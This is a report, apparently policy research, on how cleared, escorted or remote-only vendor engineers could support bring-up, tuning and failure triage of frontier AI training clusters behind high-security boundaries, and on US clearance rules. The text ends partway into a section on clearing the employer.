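# Cleared on-site vendor engineers for GPU and accelerator clusters

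## The cluster, its vendors and three forms of support

Vendor engineers work on a customer's computing cluster but are employed by the company that made its accelerators, servers or network, or by that company's service contractor. Companies that train frontier AI models rely on them during bring-up, which is the cabling, firmware work, burn-in, network validation and acceptance testing done between delivery of the hardware and the first reliable large job. Vendor engineers also tune the running cluster and help with failure triage, which means deciding which component or software layer caused a fault and whether to restart, swap, patch or escalate.

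At an ordinary commercial site, a vendor engineer can usually walk in with a visitor's badge or log in remotely. If the cluster moved behind classified-grade security, the operator would have to get those engineers cleared, escort them, or keep them outside. Pressure for such security is growing. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that the US government should treat the security of frontier laboratories as a national security matter and stop leaving it to private business judgement. The government's AI Action Plan calls for technical standards for high-security AI data centres. Guo and Tomlinson (2026) begin the groundwork for those standards in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

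### The layers of a cluster

A training cluster joins thousands of accelerators so they can work on one job as a single machine. An accelerator is a chip specialised for neural network arithmetic, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU), and has fast memory in the same package.

NVIDIA's *Key Components of the DGX SuperPOD* describes one complete cluster design, built with GB200 chips. Each server is a flat tray that holds four GPUs, two CPUs, four network cards for traffic between racks and two more for storage and management. A rack holds 18 of these trays, nine switch trays and eight power shelves. Within the rack, a network called NVLink lets all 72 GPUs read one another's memory directly. Eight racks make a "scalable unit" of 576 GPUs, and customers add units to build larger clusters.

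The fabric is the high-speed network that connects the accelerators. NVLink connects them within a rack; between racks, the operator can choose InfiniBand or Ethernet, as NVIDIA's *data center architecture* explains. A path from one rack to another runs through a network card, an optical transceiver that turns electrical signals into light, a fibre, and one or more switches with their own transceivers. Each part can fail separately.

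Storage holds the training data and the checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. The SuperPOD design puts storage on a separate network so that reading data does not compete with traffic between GPUs. Liquid cools the GPUs and processors, and air cools the rest.

Firmware, the lowest layer of software, is stored on each component. Drivers and programming tools let ordinary programs use the hardware; NVIDIA's are called CUDA and AMD's ROCm. Each server also has a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer through which an administrator can restart the server or read its sensors even when its main operating system has failed. A slow network, separate from the one users are on, connects these controllers. At a normal site, that network is a convenient way to diagnose faults remotely.

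The table shows who usually makes each layer. The last column is partly inference, because service contracts for large clusters are rarely public.

| Layer | Usual makers | Who usually services it |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator | NVIDIA and AMD; Google and Amazon design chips of their own | The chip maker, often by way of the server maker |
| Server and rack | NVIDIA, under its DGX name; Lenovo and other server makers | The company that sold the rack |
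| Fabric | NVIDIA for NVLink and InfiniBand; NVIDIA, AMD, Broadcom and Arista for Ethernet parts | The maker of the card or switch |
| Storage | Specialist storage companies | The storage company |
| Cooling | Specialist companies such as Vertiv and Schneider Electric | The cooling company or the building's operator |
| Firmware and drivers | The maker of each component | The same maker, which usually controls the source code |

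The company whose name is on a rack may not be the one that resolves every fault in it. Lenovo Press, the server maker's technical publisher, describes a Lenovo rack whose processors, GPUs and NVLink switches all follow NVIDIA's GB300 design. Lenovo can replace a tray in that rack, but a fault deep in the GPU firmware would probably still go to NVIDIA.

Network fabrics mix vendors even more. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow and colleagues, 2026) describes the networks of the largest training clusters at OpenAI and Microsoft. One cluster combines NVIDIA GPUs and network cards with switches built on both NVIDIA and Broadcom chips. Another connects AMD GPUs and network cards through switches built on Broadcom chips. People from OpenAI, Microsoft, AMD, Broadcom and NVIDIA wrote the paper, which suggests that getting such a network to work takes engineers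 from several companies.

NVIDIA's enterprise support service covers a whole SuperPOD, including compute, storage, network and software, and its infrastructure specialists help with planning, deployment and bring-up. The customer still owns and manages the hardware. When a customer assembles a cluster from several makers' parts, there may be no single company that supports all of it, and the customer's own staff have to work out which vendor to call.

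### Why one faulty part can stop the job

Most large training runs are synchronous. In each step, every group of GPUs processes its own share of the data and computes how the model's parameters should change. The groups then exchange these results, add them together and apply the same update, so they all begin the next step with the same model. No group can start the next step until the exchange is complete, so the slowest transfer limits the speed of the whole cluster. If one GPU stops responding, the others can't continue because they are waiting for its data.

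Dropping the unresponsive GPU and continuing without it is difficult, because the usual communication software needs a complete list of members when the job starts and cannot easily change it afterwards (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026, *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*). After a failure, the operator's software finds a replacement machine, every GPU sets up its connections again, and the job reloads the last checkpoint. The cluster also has to repeat the work done since that checkpoint.

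This is worse in larger clusters, because reconnecting takes longer with more GPUs and failures come more often. Suppose each of 100,000 parts had one chance in 100,000 of failing in a given hour, independently of the others. The chance that at least one fails in that hour is 1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^100,000, or about 63%. Real parts are not so uniform, but this is why a component that would seem very reliable in an office computer causes trouble daily in a cluster. At Meta, Salpekar and colleagues expected a failure every 18 minutes with 100,000 GPUs, and up to 10 minutes to recover from each.

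Engineers have found ways to limit the damage. The Meta design divides a job into replicas of several thousand GPUs. When a part fails, only the replica that contains it restarts while the others continue, which cut the stall to about 3 minutes. The network protocol that Araujo and colleagues describe spreads each connection over many paths and abandons any path that loses a packet, so training survives most faults between switches with hardly a pause. Both methods let training continue before the repair, but somebody still has to find the broken part and fix it. Both can also miss a fault that corrupts results without stopping anything.

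### Two kinds of secured site

Discussions of "cleared" engineers often run together government-classified computing and the security of a private laboratory.

In classified computing, clearance is a legal status that neither a vendor nor its customer can grant. A personnel clearance is a government decision that a person is eligible for access to classified information up to a given level. A facility clearance, despite its name, is a decision about a company, and the government reviews foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) before granting one.

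A private laboratory's model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, are commercial property. The laboratory decides for itself who may have access to them, unless the government classifies them or puts classified data into the same system.

The most detailed public proposal for how it might do so is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary consultation draft, version 0.1, with no legal force. They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a project at the non-profit Institute for Security and Technology, with advice from security staff at AI laboratories and former government officials. "SL5" stands for Security Level 5, the highest of five levels that researchers at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, set out in 2024. It means security that could plausibly defeat the most capable states' top-priority operations. The Task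 Force says in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that it aims to put US laboratories in a position to reach that level within three to six months of choosing to.

The draft's central measure is an air gap, which means that the network has no connection to any outside network. It may span several sites joined by encrypted links, but it never connects to the internet. Within this network, the draft places the model weights in even more isolated "Weight Enclaves". Training also takes place there because it needs direct access to the weights. Hardware limits how much data can leave an enclave. An enclave may run only software that the laboratory has tested and cryptographically signed, and interactive coding environments are forbidden.

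The air gap rules out remote login from the vendor's office, live error reporting and automatic firmware downloads. The ban on interactive coding also appears to stop vendor engineers from writing short scripts on the spot to test a hunch, which they do constantly. Under the current draft, each script would have to be tested and signed before it could run.

The secured boundary is the physical and network perimeter inside which protected information, such as model weights or classified data, may exist. In the SL5 draft it encloses "Red Zones", rooms built to an adapted version of the rules that US intelligence agencies use for their most sensitive material. Support can involve moving people, spare parts or files across the boundary, and each needs its own controls.

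The draft's use of "clearance" adds to the confusion between the two settings. Thiergart and colleagues sort staff into five sensitivity levels and call the highest a "clearance", but the laboratory grants it after private vetting. A government Top Secret clearance would not automatically confer that status, and the laboratory's approval would not entitle anyone to see classified information. The draft puts vendors without the top level under escort. It leaves open whether private vetting can be good enough without the government's help.

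Guo and Tomlinson's draft, on which NIST took comments until 25 September 2026, is voluntary for private organisations and leaves personnel, buildings and cooling to separate work. States have begun to pass binding laws. Nee reports in *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights* that from 1 January 2027 an Illinois act will require large frontier developers to guard their weights against theft, tampering and unauthorised access. This duty to have safeguards does not amount to a duty to employ cleared technicians.

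### Resident, escorted and remote-only support

A resident engineer is a cleared vendor engineer stationed at the customer's site. In escorted support, an uncleared engineer works inside the boundary while a cleared person watches continuously. In remote-only support, vendor engineers never enter the boundary and see only what the customer sends them. At a private laboratory, "cleared" means holding the laboratory's own authorisation for unescorted access.

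A simple fault shows how they differ. *Varuna* (2026), a paper on recovering from network faults, defines a link as "flapping" when it keeps switching between working and not working, sometimes several times a second. *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (2025) lists this as a regular problem, in which a network card runs into an error and the link resets itself.

The effect of a flapping link depends on where it is. Araujo and colleagues largely ignore flaps between switches, because traffic takes another path. When a transceiver on a switch next to the servers flapped during a job on 50,000 GPUs, throughput fell by about a quarter for a minute and then recovered. If the transceiver on a server's own network card flaps, the card loses all its ports at once, and their protocol cannot keep its connections from failing.

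If this last fault keeps coming back on one server, the cause might be the transceiver, a dirty fibre end, the card, the switch port or a firmware bug that appears only under a particular load. The usual way to narrow it down is to swap one part at a time and see whether the fault moves with the part.

A resident engineer can go to the rack, read the error counters at both ends of the link, swap the transceiver and watch the next hour of training. If the fault stays with the card, the engineer may recognise a known firmware problem. But an air gap separates an engineer working inside the boundary from the vendor's internal bug database and from colleagues who have seen the same fault elsewhere.

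An uncleared specialist under escort can make the same swaps by hand, but the site first has to approve the visit, find a cleared escort and keep protected information off any screen the visitor might see. The specialist may also have to leave the usual laptop and test equipment outside. If the fault appears only twice a day, the visit can easily end before the link drops again.

With remote-only support, the customer's own cleared operator does the work. The operator copies out the error counts and firmware versions, a reviewer checks that the file contains nothing protected, and the vendor's engineer replies with something to try. If that fails, the exchange begins again. A video call from the rack would speed things up, but the SL5 draft bans cameras, microphones and wireless devices in Red Zones. These limits don't matter much for a bad transceiver, which a competent operator would have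 replaced before asking. But to diagnose a firmware bug, the vendor's engineer may need the detailed trace that the reviewer is least willing to release.

All three arrangements are more complicated when the parts come from different vendors. In NVIDIA's design for the later B300 systems, NVIDIA supplies the transceivers and cables as well as the GPUs and switches, so its engineer can check the whole path. If the card and the switch come from different vendors, each may reasonably suspect the other's part, and a site could need two cleared engineers, or two escorted visits, for one bad link.

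Whether this is a serious obstacle to securing a large cluster depends on whether enough vendor engineers can obtain clearance in all the specialities the cluster needs. If they cannot, it also depends on how much diagnostic skill and working time the cluster loses when its operators rely on escorts and messages across the boundary instead. Neither is easy to determine from public figures. For example, NVIDIA does not publish how many cleared field engineers it employs.

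## What vendor engineers do in bring-up, tuning and failure triage

NVIDIA's standard arrangement puts most of its engineers' work at the start of a cluster's life. For DGX SuperPOD systems with B300 chips, NVIDIA's own staff lead installation and bring-up, and the customer then takes over with an account manager to call on. In accounts from working clusters, however, vendor engineers also come back to tune machines that are slower than they should be, replace parts, and explain faults that the customer's own staff could not.

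### Bring-up

NVIDIA Infrastructure Specialists (NVIS), the group that leads this work, also trains the customer's staff. A new owner can take on a "startup engineer" from NVIDIA to help manage and maintain the cluster.

Installers start with a physical inspection. They use NVIDIA's *Deployment Summary Validation Checklist* for racks of GB200 and GB300 chips to confirm that power and cooling are sufficient, that the cables match the design, and that no tray, switch or power shelf is missing. NVIDIA's installation guide for the same racks gives the order of the later steps. The installers set up the head nodes, which control the other servers, and the network that the head nodes use to load an operating system onto each machine. Then they switch on the racks, update the firmware and install Slurm, a scheduler that assigns jobs to servers.

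The firmware update is a large enough task that NVIDIA's *GB200/GB300 Rack Firmware Update* refers installers to a separate manual. Installers aim for a baseline, a set of versions for all the components that the makers have tested together. For one of its GPU servers, Cisco lists versions for the network card, solid-state drives, GPU programming tools and communication software, but tells owners to check a current compatibility list first because the working combinations change.

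A small mismatch between firmware and hardware can stop a machine from working. In release notes for GB300 racks, NVIDIA tells customers to patch one version of the system firmware, because without the patch any system with Micron or Hynix memory modules fails to boot. The same release needs a new cryptographic key before its networking software will work. Someone unfamiliar with the release could easily spend a day suspecting the memory, but an engineer who knows it can deal with both problems quickly.

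The next step is burn-in, in which the installers run the hardware under heavy load long enough for weak parts to fail before a real job depends on them. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, burned in two clusters before relying on them for its OLMo 2 models. Its paper *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) mentions badly seated cables and a wrong ordering of the servers in NCCL, NVIDIA's library for communication between GPUs. The institute worked closely with the hardware vendors throughout, and the paper calls them "indispensable".

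A cluster can be slow even when every part passes its own test, because the servers are listed in the wrong order. GPUs often pass data along a chain, each to the next on the list, so a bad order can send traffic on a longer path through the switches.

For this reason the installers have to test the network as a whole as well as link by link. For a single link, they can check the port for its status, speed and error count, and compare the far end with the cabling plan. Then they run NVIDIA's nccl-tests, which make the GPUs exchange data in the same ways that training does. In an all-gather, every GPU collects a piece of data from each of the others. In a reduce-scatter, the GPUs add up their results and each keeps one slice of the sum. The installers compare the measured bandwidth with what the design should deliver. If a large group is slow, they can keep splitting it in half and testing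 each half until they find the bad link or server.

Some faults appear only at full size. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a Korean cluster of 63 servers with 504 B200 GPUs. Five organisations ran it together: SK Telecom, the model developer Upstage, the storage company VAST Data, NVIDIA's Korean branch, and Lablup, which makes the scheduling software. Initial tests on a few servers went well, but when the operators scaled up to 60, starting a training job took more than eight hours instead of minutes.

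Each server's storage traffic looked normal by itself. The teams put their measurements on one timeline and found that large, orderly reads by the application were reaching the storage system as many small random ones, which overwhelmed the service that keeps track of files. They changed how the application divided its files and how the storage system deleted files and read ahead. Start-up fell to under eight minutes. Lablup concludes that no single team could have found the cause. It has an interest in that conclusion because it sells the kind of software that pooled the measurements, but the repair did require changes to both the application and the storage system.

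NVIDIA's fullest account of an NVIS project is of its work for the Japanese company SoftBank, where the NVIS team connected 510 DGX B200 systems in two clusters. SoftBank had little experience with machines of this size and asked for an earlier finish than planned. According to NVIDIA, the site was short of power, so the team ran some tests outside normal hours. When networking components had problems, the team borrowed parts from the second cluster to keep the first on schedule. Working at night and moving parts freely between rooms would be much harder to arrange behind a secured boundary than at a commercial site.

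NVIDIA estimates that cutting installation from over six months to three weeks can save a customer up to $150 million, at $1 million for each day a cluster of about 8,000 GPUs sits idle. The daily cost is useful as an order of magnitude, but the total is weaker evidence because it assumes that a customer without NVIS would take six months, and NVIDIA names no customer that did.

Even a cluster sold as a single product, such as DGX SuperPOD, brings in other companies' staff. NetApp's professional services team installs the company's storage in every SuperPOD that uses it.

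Field engineers also bring knowledge that hardly anyone outside the vendor has when a product is new. In a job notice open until at least January 2026, NVIDIA advertised for a *Cluster Deployment Operations Engineer* to link its product engineers with the NVIS field team. The engineer would turn design changes into deployment guides and validation procedures, and brief the field team on them regularly. NVIS therefore has instructions for a new rack, and a way to reach its designers, when the first units ship. A laboratory that buys the first racks of a new generation can't easily hire people with that knowledge elsewhere.

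Bring-up ends with acceptance tests, which check whether the cluster reaches an agreed level of performance. Contracts for large clusters are rarely public, but NVIDIA publishes the threshold for Exemplar Cloud, its validation scheme for cloud providers. A cluster must reach 95% of the throughput of NVIDIA's reference design. NVIDIA has also described how its engineers investigated several clusters that fell short.

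### Tuning

NVIDIA routinely sees performance gaps of 8% to 12% between partners' clusters and its own reference design on identical hardware and workloads. The cause is often a handful of settings that each reduce performance by a few percent. At NVIDIA's figure of $1 million a day for 8,000 GPUs, a 10% shortfall wastes $100,000 a day. On 100,000 GPUs, it would waste about $1.25 million a day if costs rise in proportion.

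A cluster of GB300 systems trained a 15-billion-parameter model 31% slower than it should have. Single servers performed normally. The slowdown appeared at 512 GPUs, where a recording of GPU activity showed time lost to all-gathers and reduce-scatters, which suggested a network problem. The engineers ran nccl-tests with different software versions, assignments of processes to processors, and communication options.

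The important setting was the number of queue pairs per connection. A queue pair is two work lists, one for sending and one for receiving, that software uses to pass data to a network card. The default of one left much of the new network's capacity unused, so the engineers raised the number to four.

On NVIDIA's reference cluster, the new setting cut the time for one training iteration from about 1.09 seconds to 0.83. The comparison run took 0.76 seconds, so the setting closed about four fifths of the gap. A mismatch in NCCL versions explained part of the rest. NVIDIA's summary attributes the whole 31% to the setting, which slightly overstates its effect. NVIDIA also advises against raising the value everywhere, since on another network the change may only add work for the CPU.

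The other three investigations ended in quite different places:

- On GB200 servers running virtual machines, a training job took at least 12% longer because memory-management commands were waiting in a single queue. The cure was a feature of NVIDIA's Grace processor that needs a particular driver in the operating system.
- An H100 cluster was 12% slow, partly because a power setting kept idle processor cores awake. The busy cores then had too little power to reach full speed. Correcting this and separating competing processes reduced the gap to 3%.
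- A B200 cluster trained 13% to 53% below the reference. A file describing the hardware's layout existed on the server but was missing inside the container, the sealed software package in which the job ran. NCCL guessed the layout and reported no error, and tests from outside the container looked fine.

A capable operator could have found any of these problems. The diagnostic tools are widely available, and NVIDIA published the cases so that customers could look for them themselves. But NVIDIA's engineers had a second cluster they knew was fast, and an operator without one may have no reason to suspect that its own is slow. NVIDIA's method also requires administrator rights on at least one server and a realistic training job to measure. A lab guarding its model weights would be reluctant to give an outsider either.

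In a dispute over export controls, John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, wrote to the US Commerce Secretary on 28 January 2026 about help NVIDIA had given the Chinese AI company DeepSeek (House Select Committee on China, 2026). He cited NVIDIA records as showing that its staff had helped DeepSeek make large gains in training efficiency through "optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware". According to an internal NVIDIA report, full training of the DeepSeek-V3 model needed only 2.788 million GPU hours on H800 chips. Moolenaar wrote that US developers typically need more for frontier models. His letter quotes NVIDIA's stated reason for helping, which was to promote the AI ecosystem and improve its own products.

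The letter is good evidence that NVIDIA took part and thought the result worth boasting about. It doesn't show how much NVIDIA contributed, because nobody trained the model without its help for comparison. Moolenaar also had reason to rate NVIDIA's contribution highly, since he was arguing against letting US chips advance China's military. DeepSeek's engineers were strong, and had already described a cluster of their own design in *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (2024). If even they gained from NVIDIA's advice, other frontier laboratories probably would too.

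### Failure triage

When a GPU fails, NVIDIA's driver usually writes a numbered code called an Xid to the server's log. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Xid Errors with the Xid Catalog* matches these codes with actions such as restarting the application, resetting the GPU or contacting support. For several memory errors, NVIDIA's *GPU Node Triage* instructs operators to give the server no new work, let it finish its current work, then reset the GPU, and to report the GPU if the errors continue.

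An Xid code doesn't always identify the cause. Xid 13, for example, can come from a hardware fault or a mistake in the user's program, and NVIDIA's *GPU Debug Guidelines* recommends field diagnostics to find out which. According to NVIDIA's *Xid Errors*, hardware problems go to the hardware vendor, which runs its own diagnostic process, and driver problems go to NVIDIA as bug reports. Some sellers act as a single point of contact. Cisco takes every customer case for its design based on GB300 racks, does the first triage and passes on cases that belong to a partner.

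Operators waste time when they misjudge which layer caused a failure. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) traces a month of incidents at the Chinese technology company, in jobs on more than 2,000 GPUs. Of 62 illegal memory accesses, 41 came from the company's own code and 21 from the infrastructure, so calling the hardware vendor each time would have been wrong about two times in three. Of 26 jobs that hung, the infrastructure caused 21.

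Parts that degrade without failing are harder to find. NVIDIA gives the example of an InfiniBand link whose error rate creeps up. The link keeps resending data, every other GPU waits for the one using that link, and the team needs six hours to find the cause while its usual indicators look normal. *MCCL* (2026) cites evidence that slowdowns from network congestion last 72 minutes on average, and that those from faulty hardware can last much longer. Links also fail outright, and the same paper estimates that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would lose its first link within half an hour even if each link lasted five years on average.

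### How often clusters fail

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's training job on 16,384 GPUs stopped 466 times in 54 days. Meta had planned 47 of those stops, and the other 419 were unexpected. GPU problems caused 58.7% of the unexpected stops, more than any other category. The job still spent more than 90% of its time on useful training.

In February 2026 Salpekar and colleagues reported on a later, recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs, which spent 95% to 97% of its time on useful training. They sorted 678 interruptions by component and attributed 78% to hardware. GPU memory accounted for the largest share, 22.9%, followed by devices on the PCIe bus, which connects a server's processor to its cards, at 18.0%. Faults in the GPUs' computing circuits, once the most common cause, fell to 7.4% after Meta addressed specific failures and began removing malfunctioning GPUs faster.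 Switches and cables caused 5.3%.

This job had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. The Llama 3 figures work out to 3.8, based on eight GPUs per server. The rate per server seems to have fallen by about 40%, although Meta may have counted interruptions differently each time. The total did not fall, because the later job was twice as large.

ByteDance's figures are very different from Meta's. Wan and colleagues recorded incidents in 778,135 training jobs over three months. CUDA errors made up 36.1% of incidents, and staff stopping a job to change its code or data another 17.3%. Full disks accounted for 5.0% and GPU memory errors for only 0.3%. Much of the difference arises because Wan and colleagues counted symptoms instead of failed components and included jobs of every kind. Meta's 78% describes very large jobs on a mature system, which are the most relevant to a frontier laboratory,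 but it should not be read as a general rate for AI computing.

The Korean study is much smaller but follows individual machines. Lablup analysed 55 days of measurements and 73 days of logs, which covered 224 multi-server training sessions. Operators kept some servers out of jobs, and three of the 63 servers accounted for over half of these exclusions. An exclusion is an operator's judgement and doesn't prove a defect. Operators excluded some servers only because they had become slow. Of 21 failures Lablup examined, ten had an Xid that identified the server and the time, and the other eleven were hard to locate automatically.

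Meta similarly traced 37 interruptions to just seven servers. The interruptions came from numerical errors and silent data corruption, in which a chip computes wrong results without reporting an error, and some of the investigations took days. Repairs may therefore cluster on a few bad machines, which would help a site where each vendor visit is expensive.

### Three classes of fault

For a secured site, what it takes to resolve a fault matters more than which component failed. The classes below are this report's own, and none of these companies reports its failures this way.

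| Class of fault | What ends it | What the vendor must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Operator-fixable | A restart, a reset, a changed setting or a correction to the operator's own code | Nothing beyond published instructions |
| Spare-part | A new part, fitted and tested | The part, and often a technician |
| Vendor-only | New firmware or a new driver, or an explanation of a defect inside a component | Source code, design data or laboratory analysis |

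Faults that operators can fix are common, but estimates of their share vary widely. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) cites two studies of how often training can resume on the same hardware without repair. A restart resolved 22.7% of failures across 19 large jobs at ByteDance, and could resolve 73% in a study of 256 GPUs. The ByteDance figure is probably the better guide to a frontier cluster because it comes from large production jobs.

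Replacing the faulty server with a spare gets the job running again even more often. *Flare* (2025) reports from experience that this generally resolves operating system crashes, GPU failures and network disruptions, though the faulty machine still needs repair.

*The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development* (2024) gives the clearest account of who does such repairs. IBM ran Vela, a cluster with thousands of NVIDIA GPUs, for two years. About 2% of its servers crashed in an average month, and 5% in the worst. The main cause was faults in the board that holds the GPUs, and faults in NVLink and its switches were a distant second. Servers with these faults had to leave the cluster, and the vendor usually repaired or replaced them. IBM's own staff replaced failed memory modules, so those servers came back sooner. IBM kept about 10% of its servers in reserve so that jobs didn't have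 to wait.

Both kinds of repair involve replacing a faulty part with a spare. They differ in who is allowed, trained and equipped to do the work, and a contract can change that. NVIDIA already offers both on-site engineers who replace parts and a stock of spares at the customer's site.

IBM's most frequent problem was a PCIe link that dropped to a fraction of its proper speed. Resetting the device, often by restarting the virtual machine, fixed it at least 95% of the time, so operators could usually handle it themselves. When IBM described the problem, its engineers were still looking for the cause. If the cause was in the firmware, they could keep resetting devices, but only the firmware's maker could stop the problem from recurring.

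Faults that only the vendor can fix can look like broken parts at first. In the Meta job, a firmware bug made some solid-state drives stop accepting writes. Meta's software detected and removed the affected servers, but replacement drives with the same firmware would have had the same bug. Dell's support article *PowerEdge* describes GPUs that disappear from one of its servers. They may return after a power cycle, and the affected slots can change. The cause is usually errors in the retimers, small chips that refresh the signal between processor and GPU, and Dell released an update. A technician who only swapped parts might have replaced several healthy GPUs before suspecting anything else.

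Diagnosing the newest chips seems to require more of the vendor's internal knowledge. Google Cloud's *Genera un informe de errores de NVIDIA para las GPU Blackwell*, a Spanish-language guide for customers, explains that NVIDIA's standard bug report omits essential data for Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200 and GB200. The missing data include the physical state of the NVLink connections, values from the GPU's internal registers and raw diagnostic output from the firmware. An operator can collect all of this, but interpreting it probably requires design documents that NVIDIA doesn't publish.

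The class of a fault can also change from one GPU generation to the next. Xid 119 indicates a problem with the small processor that manages the GPU. On DeepSeek's 2024 cluster, this error required field diagnostics, and most of the affected GPUs had to go back to the vendor. For its B200 cluster, Lablup follows NVIDIA's classification and lists a GPU reset as the remedy.

No public source gives the share of faults that only the vendor can fix. Meta's categories can't be used to work it out, because a GPU memory error might need a restart, a new GPU or a firmware change. The number of interruptions would also be a poor measure of dependence on vendors, because one firmware bug can stop hundreds of jobs until the vendor corrects it, while hundreds of failed transceivers can be repaired without special knowledge.

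### What the strongest laboratories still cannot do

SoftBank and the Allen Institute are not typical of the companies that might move a frontier cluster behind a secured boundary. The largest laboratories have infrastructure teams that build their own tools and sometimes know more about a fault than the vendor does.

Meta has written its own version of NCCL. Its paper *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (2025) describes a job on 8,000 GPUs that kept restarting, with error logs that contained too little detail to explain why. Meta's engineers confirmed that a network card was at fault and moved the job to healthy servers.

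*EROICA* (2025) describes a job on 2,560 H800 GPUs that was taking nine seconds per iteration instead of five. The operators' tool found abnormal behaviour on more than 300 GPUs in over 40 servers. Part of the problem was that GPUs were throttling for 0.1 to 10 milliseconds at a time, too briefly to trigger NVIDIA's built-in alerts. The operators diagnosed the problem themselves, then asked the hardware vendor to repair the machines.

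ByteDance has also found NVIDIA's diagnostic program inadequate. Wan and colleagues report that it caught only 70% of the silent data corruption it should have found, so they wrote their own tests. The program once slowed the GPUs by removing a limit ByteDance had set on their clock frequency. The company often doesn't look for the exact cause of a failure. It may remove a group of eight servers when only one or two are faulty, because leaving GPUs idle during diagnosis costs more than setting aside the healthy machines. One job on 9,600 GPUs spent up to 97% of its time on useful training over three months.

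The largest laboratories don't depend on vendor engineers to keep a job running from hour to hour. Their tools locate a bad machine, and the job continues without it. Someone still has to repair the machine, and the laboratory usually can't rewrite a supplier's closed firmware or examine a defect inside a chip.

It also can't see whether the vendor's other customers have already had the same fault. Even NVIDIA's own engineers face similar limits on someone else's premises, where their skill helps less if another company controls the layer that has failed. *Operating Tens of Thousands of GPUs on Hyperscalers* (Hoffman and Smith, 2026), which draws on two years of managing GPU fleets, lists "invisible" states in the underlying layers and differences between machines among the difficulties.

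Operators probably depend most on vendor engineers when hardware is new. Wan and colleagues found that diagnostic tools lag behind each generation of GPUs, and that their own workarounds were most valuable in the early months of a new cluster. Frontier laboratories buy each new generation as it appears and keep extending their clusters, so their bring-up work is more ongoing than a one-time event.

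There is little public evidence of vendor staff embedded at these laboratories. The best-documented arrangement is the Korean cluster, with NVIDIA as one of five joint operators, and it was small. No public account describes vendor engineers stationed at OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Microsoft in similar detail. The joint paper on OpenAI's and Microsoft's networks suggests close cooperation with vendors but doesn't show who worked where. Such arrangements may well exist unreported, since neither vendors nor laboratories have much reason to publicise them.

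An on-site vendor engineer may help less with the hardest faults than with bring-up. When only the vendor can resolve a fault, the field engineer usually collects the data, sends it to the people who wrote the firmware or designed the chip, and waits for an answer.

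## What it takes to clear a vendor's engineer

A vendor engineer needs three favourable decisions before working unescorted on a classified cluster. The government must find the engineer eligible for access to classified information, and the employer eligible for classified work. Whoever is responsible for the information must then agree that the engineer needs it for the specific job.

| Decision | Who makes it | What it leaves open |
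|---|---|---|
| Personnel clearance | A government security agency | Whether the engineer may see any given document or machine |
| Facility clearance | A government security agency, once a sponsor has put the company forward | Which employees are eligible, and whether the company may keep classified material in its own offices |
| Access to particular information | The holder of the information or, for the most sensitive categories, the agency that controls them | Access to anything else |

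The rules for contractors are in Part 117 of Title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which the government keeps up to date online as the eCFR. The Department of Defense (2020) turned them from an operating manual into a regulation. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) applies them to defence contractors. The Department of Energy controls nuclear information and has its own orders.

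### Clearing the person

An engineer can't apply for a clearance; the employer has to start the process, and only after determining that the engineer needs access to classified information to carry out a classified contract. The engineer fills in the SF-86, a long government questionnaire about a person's life and contacts. The employer's security officer checks that the form is complete and may not use it for anything else. Investigators then search records, automatically where possible, and may interview people. Some agencies also require a polygraph. If government adjudicators approve, the engineer signs a non-disclosure agreement in front of a witness.

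The depth of the investigation depends on the level of clearance. SLAC's *DOE O 472.2A, Personnel Security* (2023) describes how the two families of clearance overlap. SLAC is a physics laboratory that Stanford University runs for the Department of Energy, and this document is its compliance plan, which reproduces the department's order clause by clause. In the table, "Restricted Data" is the legal category for information about nuclear weapons and the production and use of nuclear material.

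| Clearance | Information it can open | Investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential or Secret | National security information up to that level | Lower tier |
| L | Restricted Data classified Confidential, and national security information up to Secret | Lower tier |
| Top Secret | National security information at every level | Higher tier |
| Q | Restricted Data at every level, and national security information up to Top Secret | Higher tier |

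Agencies have to accept one another's investigations if they were thorough enough for the access required. An engineer with a Q clearance from work at a nuclear weapons laboratory should therefore be able to get a Top Secret clearance for a defence cluster without a second investigation, unless new adverse information has emerged.

The government can also grant temporary eligibility before it finishes the investigation, if it has found nothing adverse. This could matter a lot for bring-up, which may end long before a full investigation does. Temporary eligibility normally lasts no more than a year, and the engineer can't appeal if the government withdraws it. A temporary Secret clearance doesn't cover Restricted Data or communications security information, which includes the keys for government encryption equipment. An engineer with only that clearance might be able to work on the GPUs of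 a classified cluster but not on the encryptors that join it to another site.

The limits on clearing staff in advance are especially awkward for vendors. Under the eCFR rules, a company must limit its clearance requests to the minimum its contracts need, and may not use them to build a "cache of cleared employees". The Department of Energy's order similarly forbids contractors to create a pool of cleared staff or to request clearances for classified work not yet specified. NVIDIA, for example, couldn't have 200 field engineers cleared this year just because it expected frontier laboratories to want them in 2028.

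A vendor can still build up some cleared staff from one contract to the next. If an engineer's access ends only because a contract has finished, the employer can restore it for the next contract without a new investigation, as long as the engineer still works there and the original investigation is still current. An employer may also start the process for a recruit who has accepted a written offer, if the job will begin within 45 days of the clearance being granted. Both provisions favour companies that already do classified work.

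The department also forbids contractors to request a clearance merely to avoid escorting someone. SLAC's copy of the order contains an exception for workers who don't need classified information for their jobs but could come across it by accident because of where they work. A federal site manager may require clearances for them if cost or operational needs justify it and the site can't reasonably prevent the exposure in another way. A technician who replaces parts in a classified machine room fits this description fairly well, but only the site manager can make the decision, not the vendor or the operator.

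### Clearing the employer

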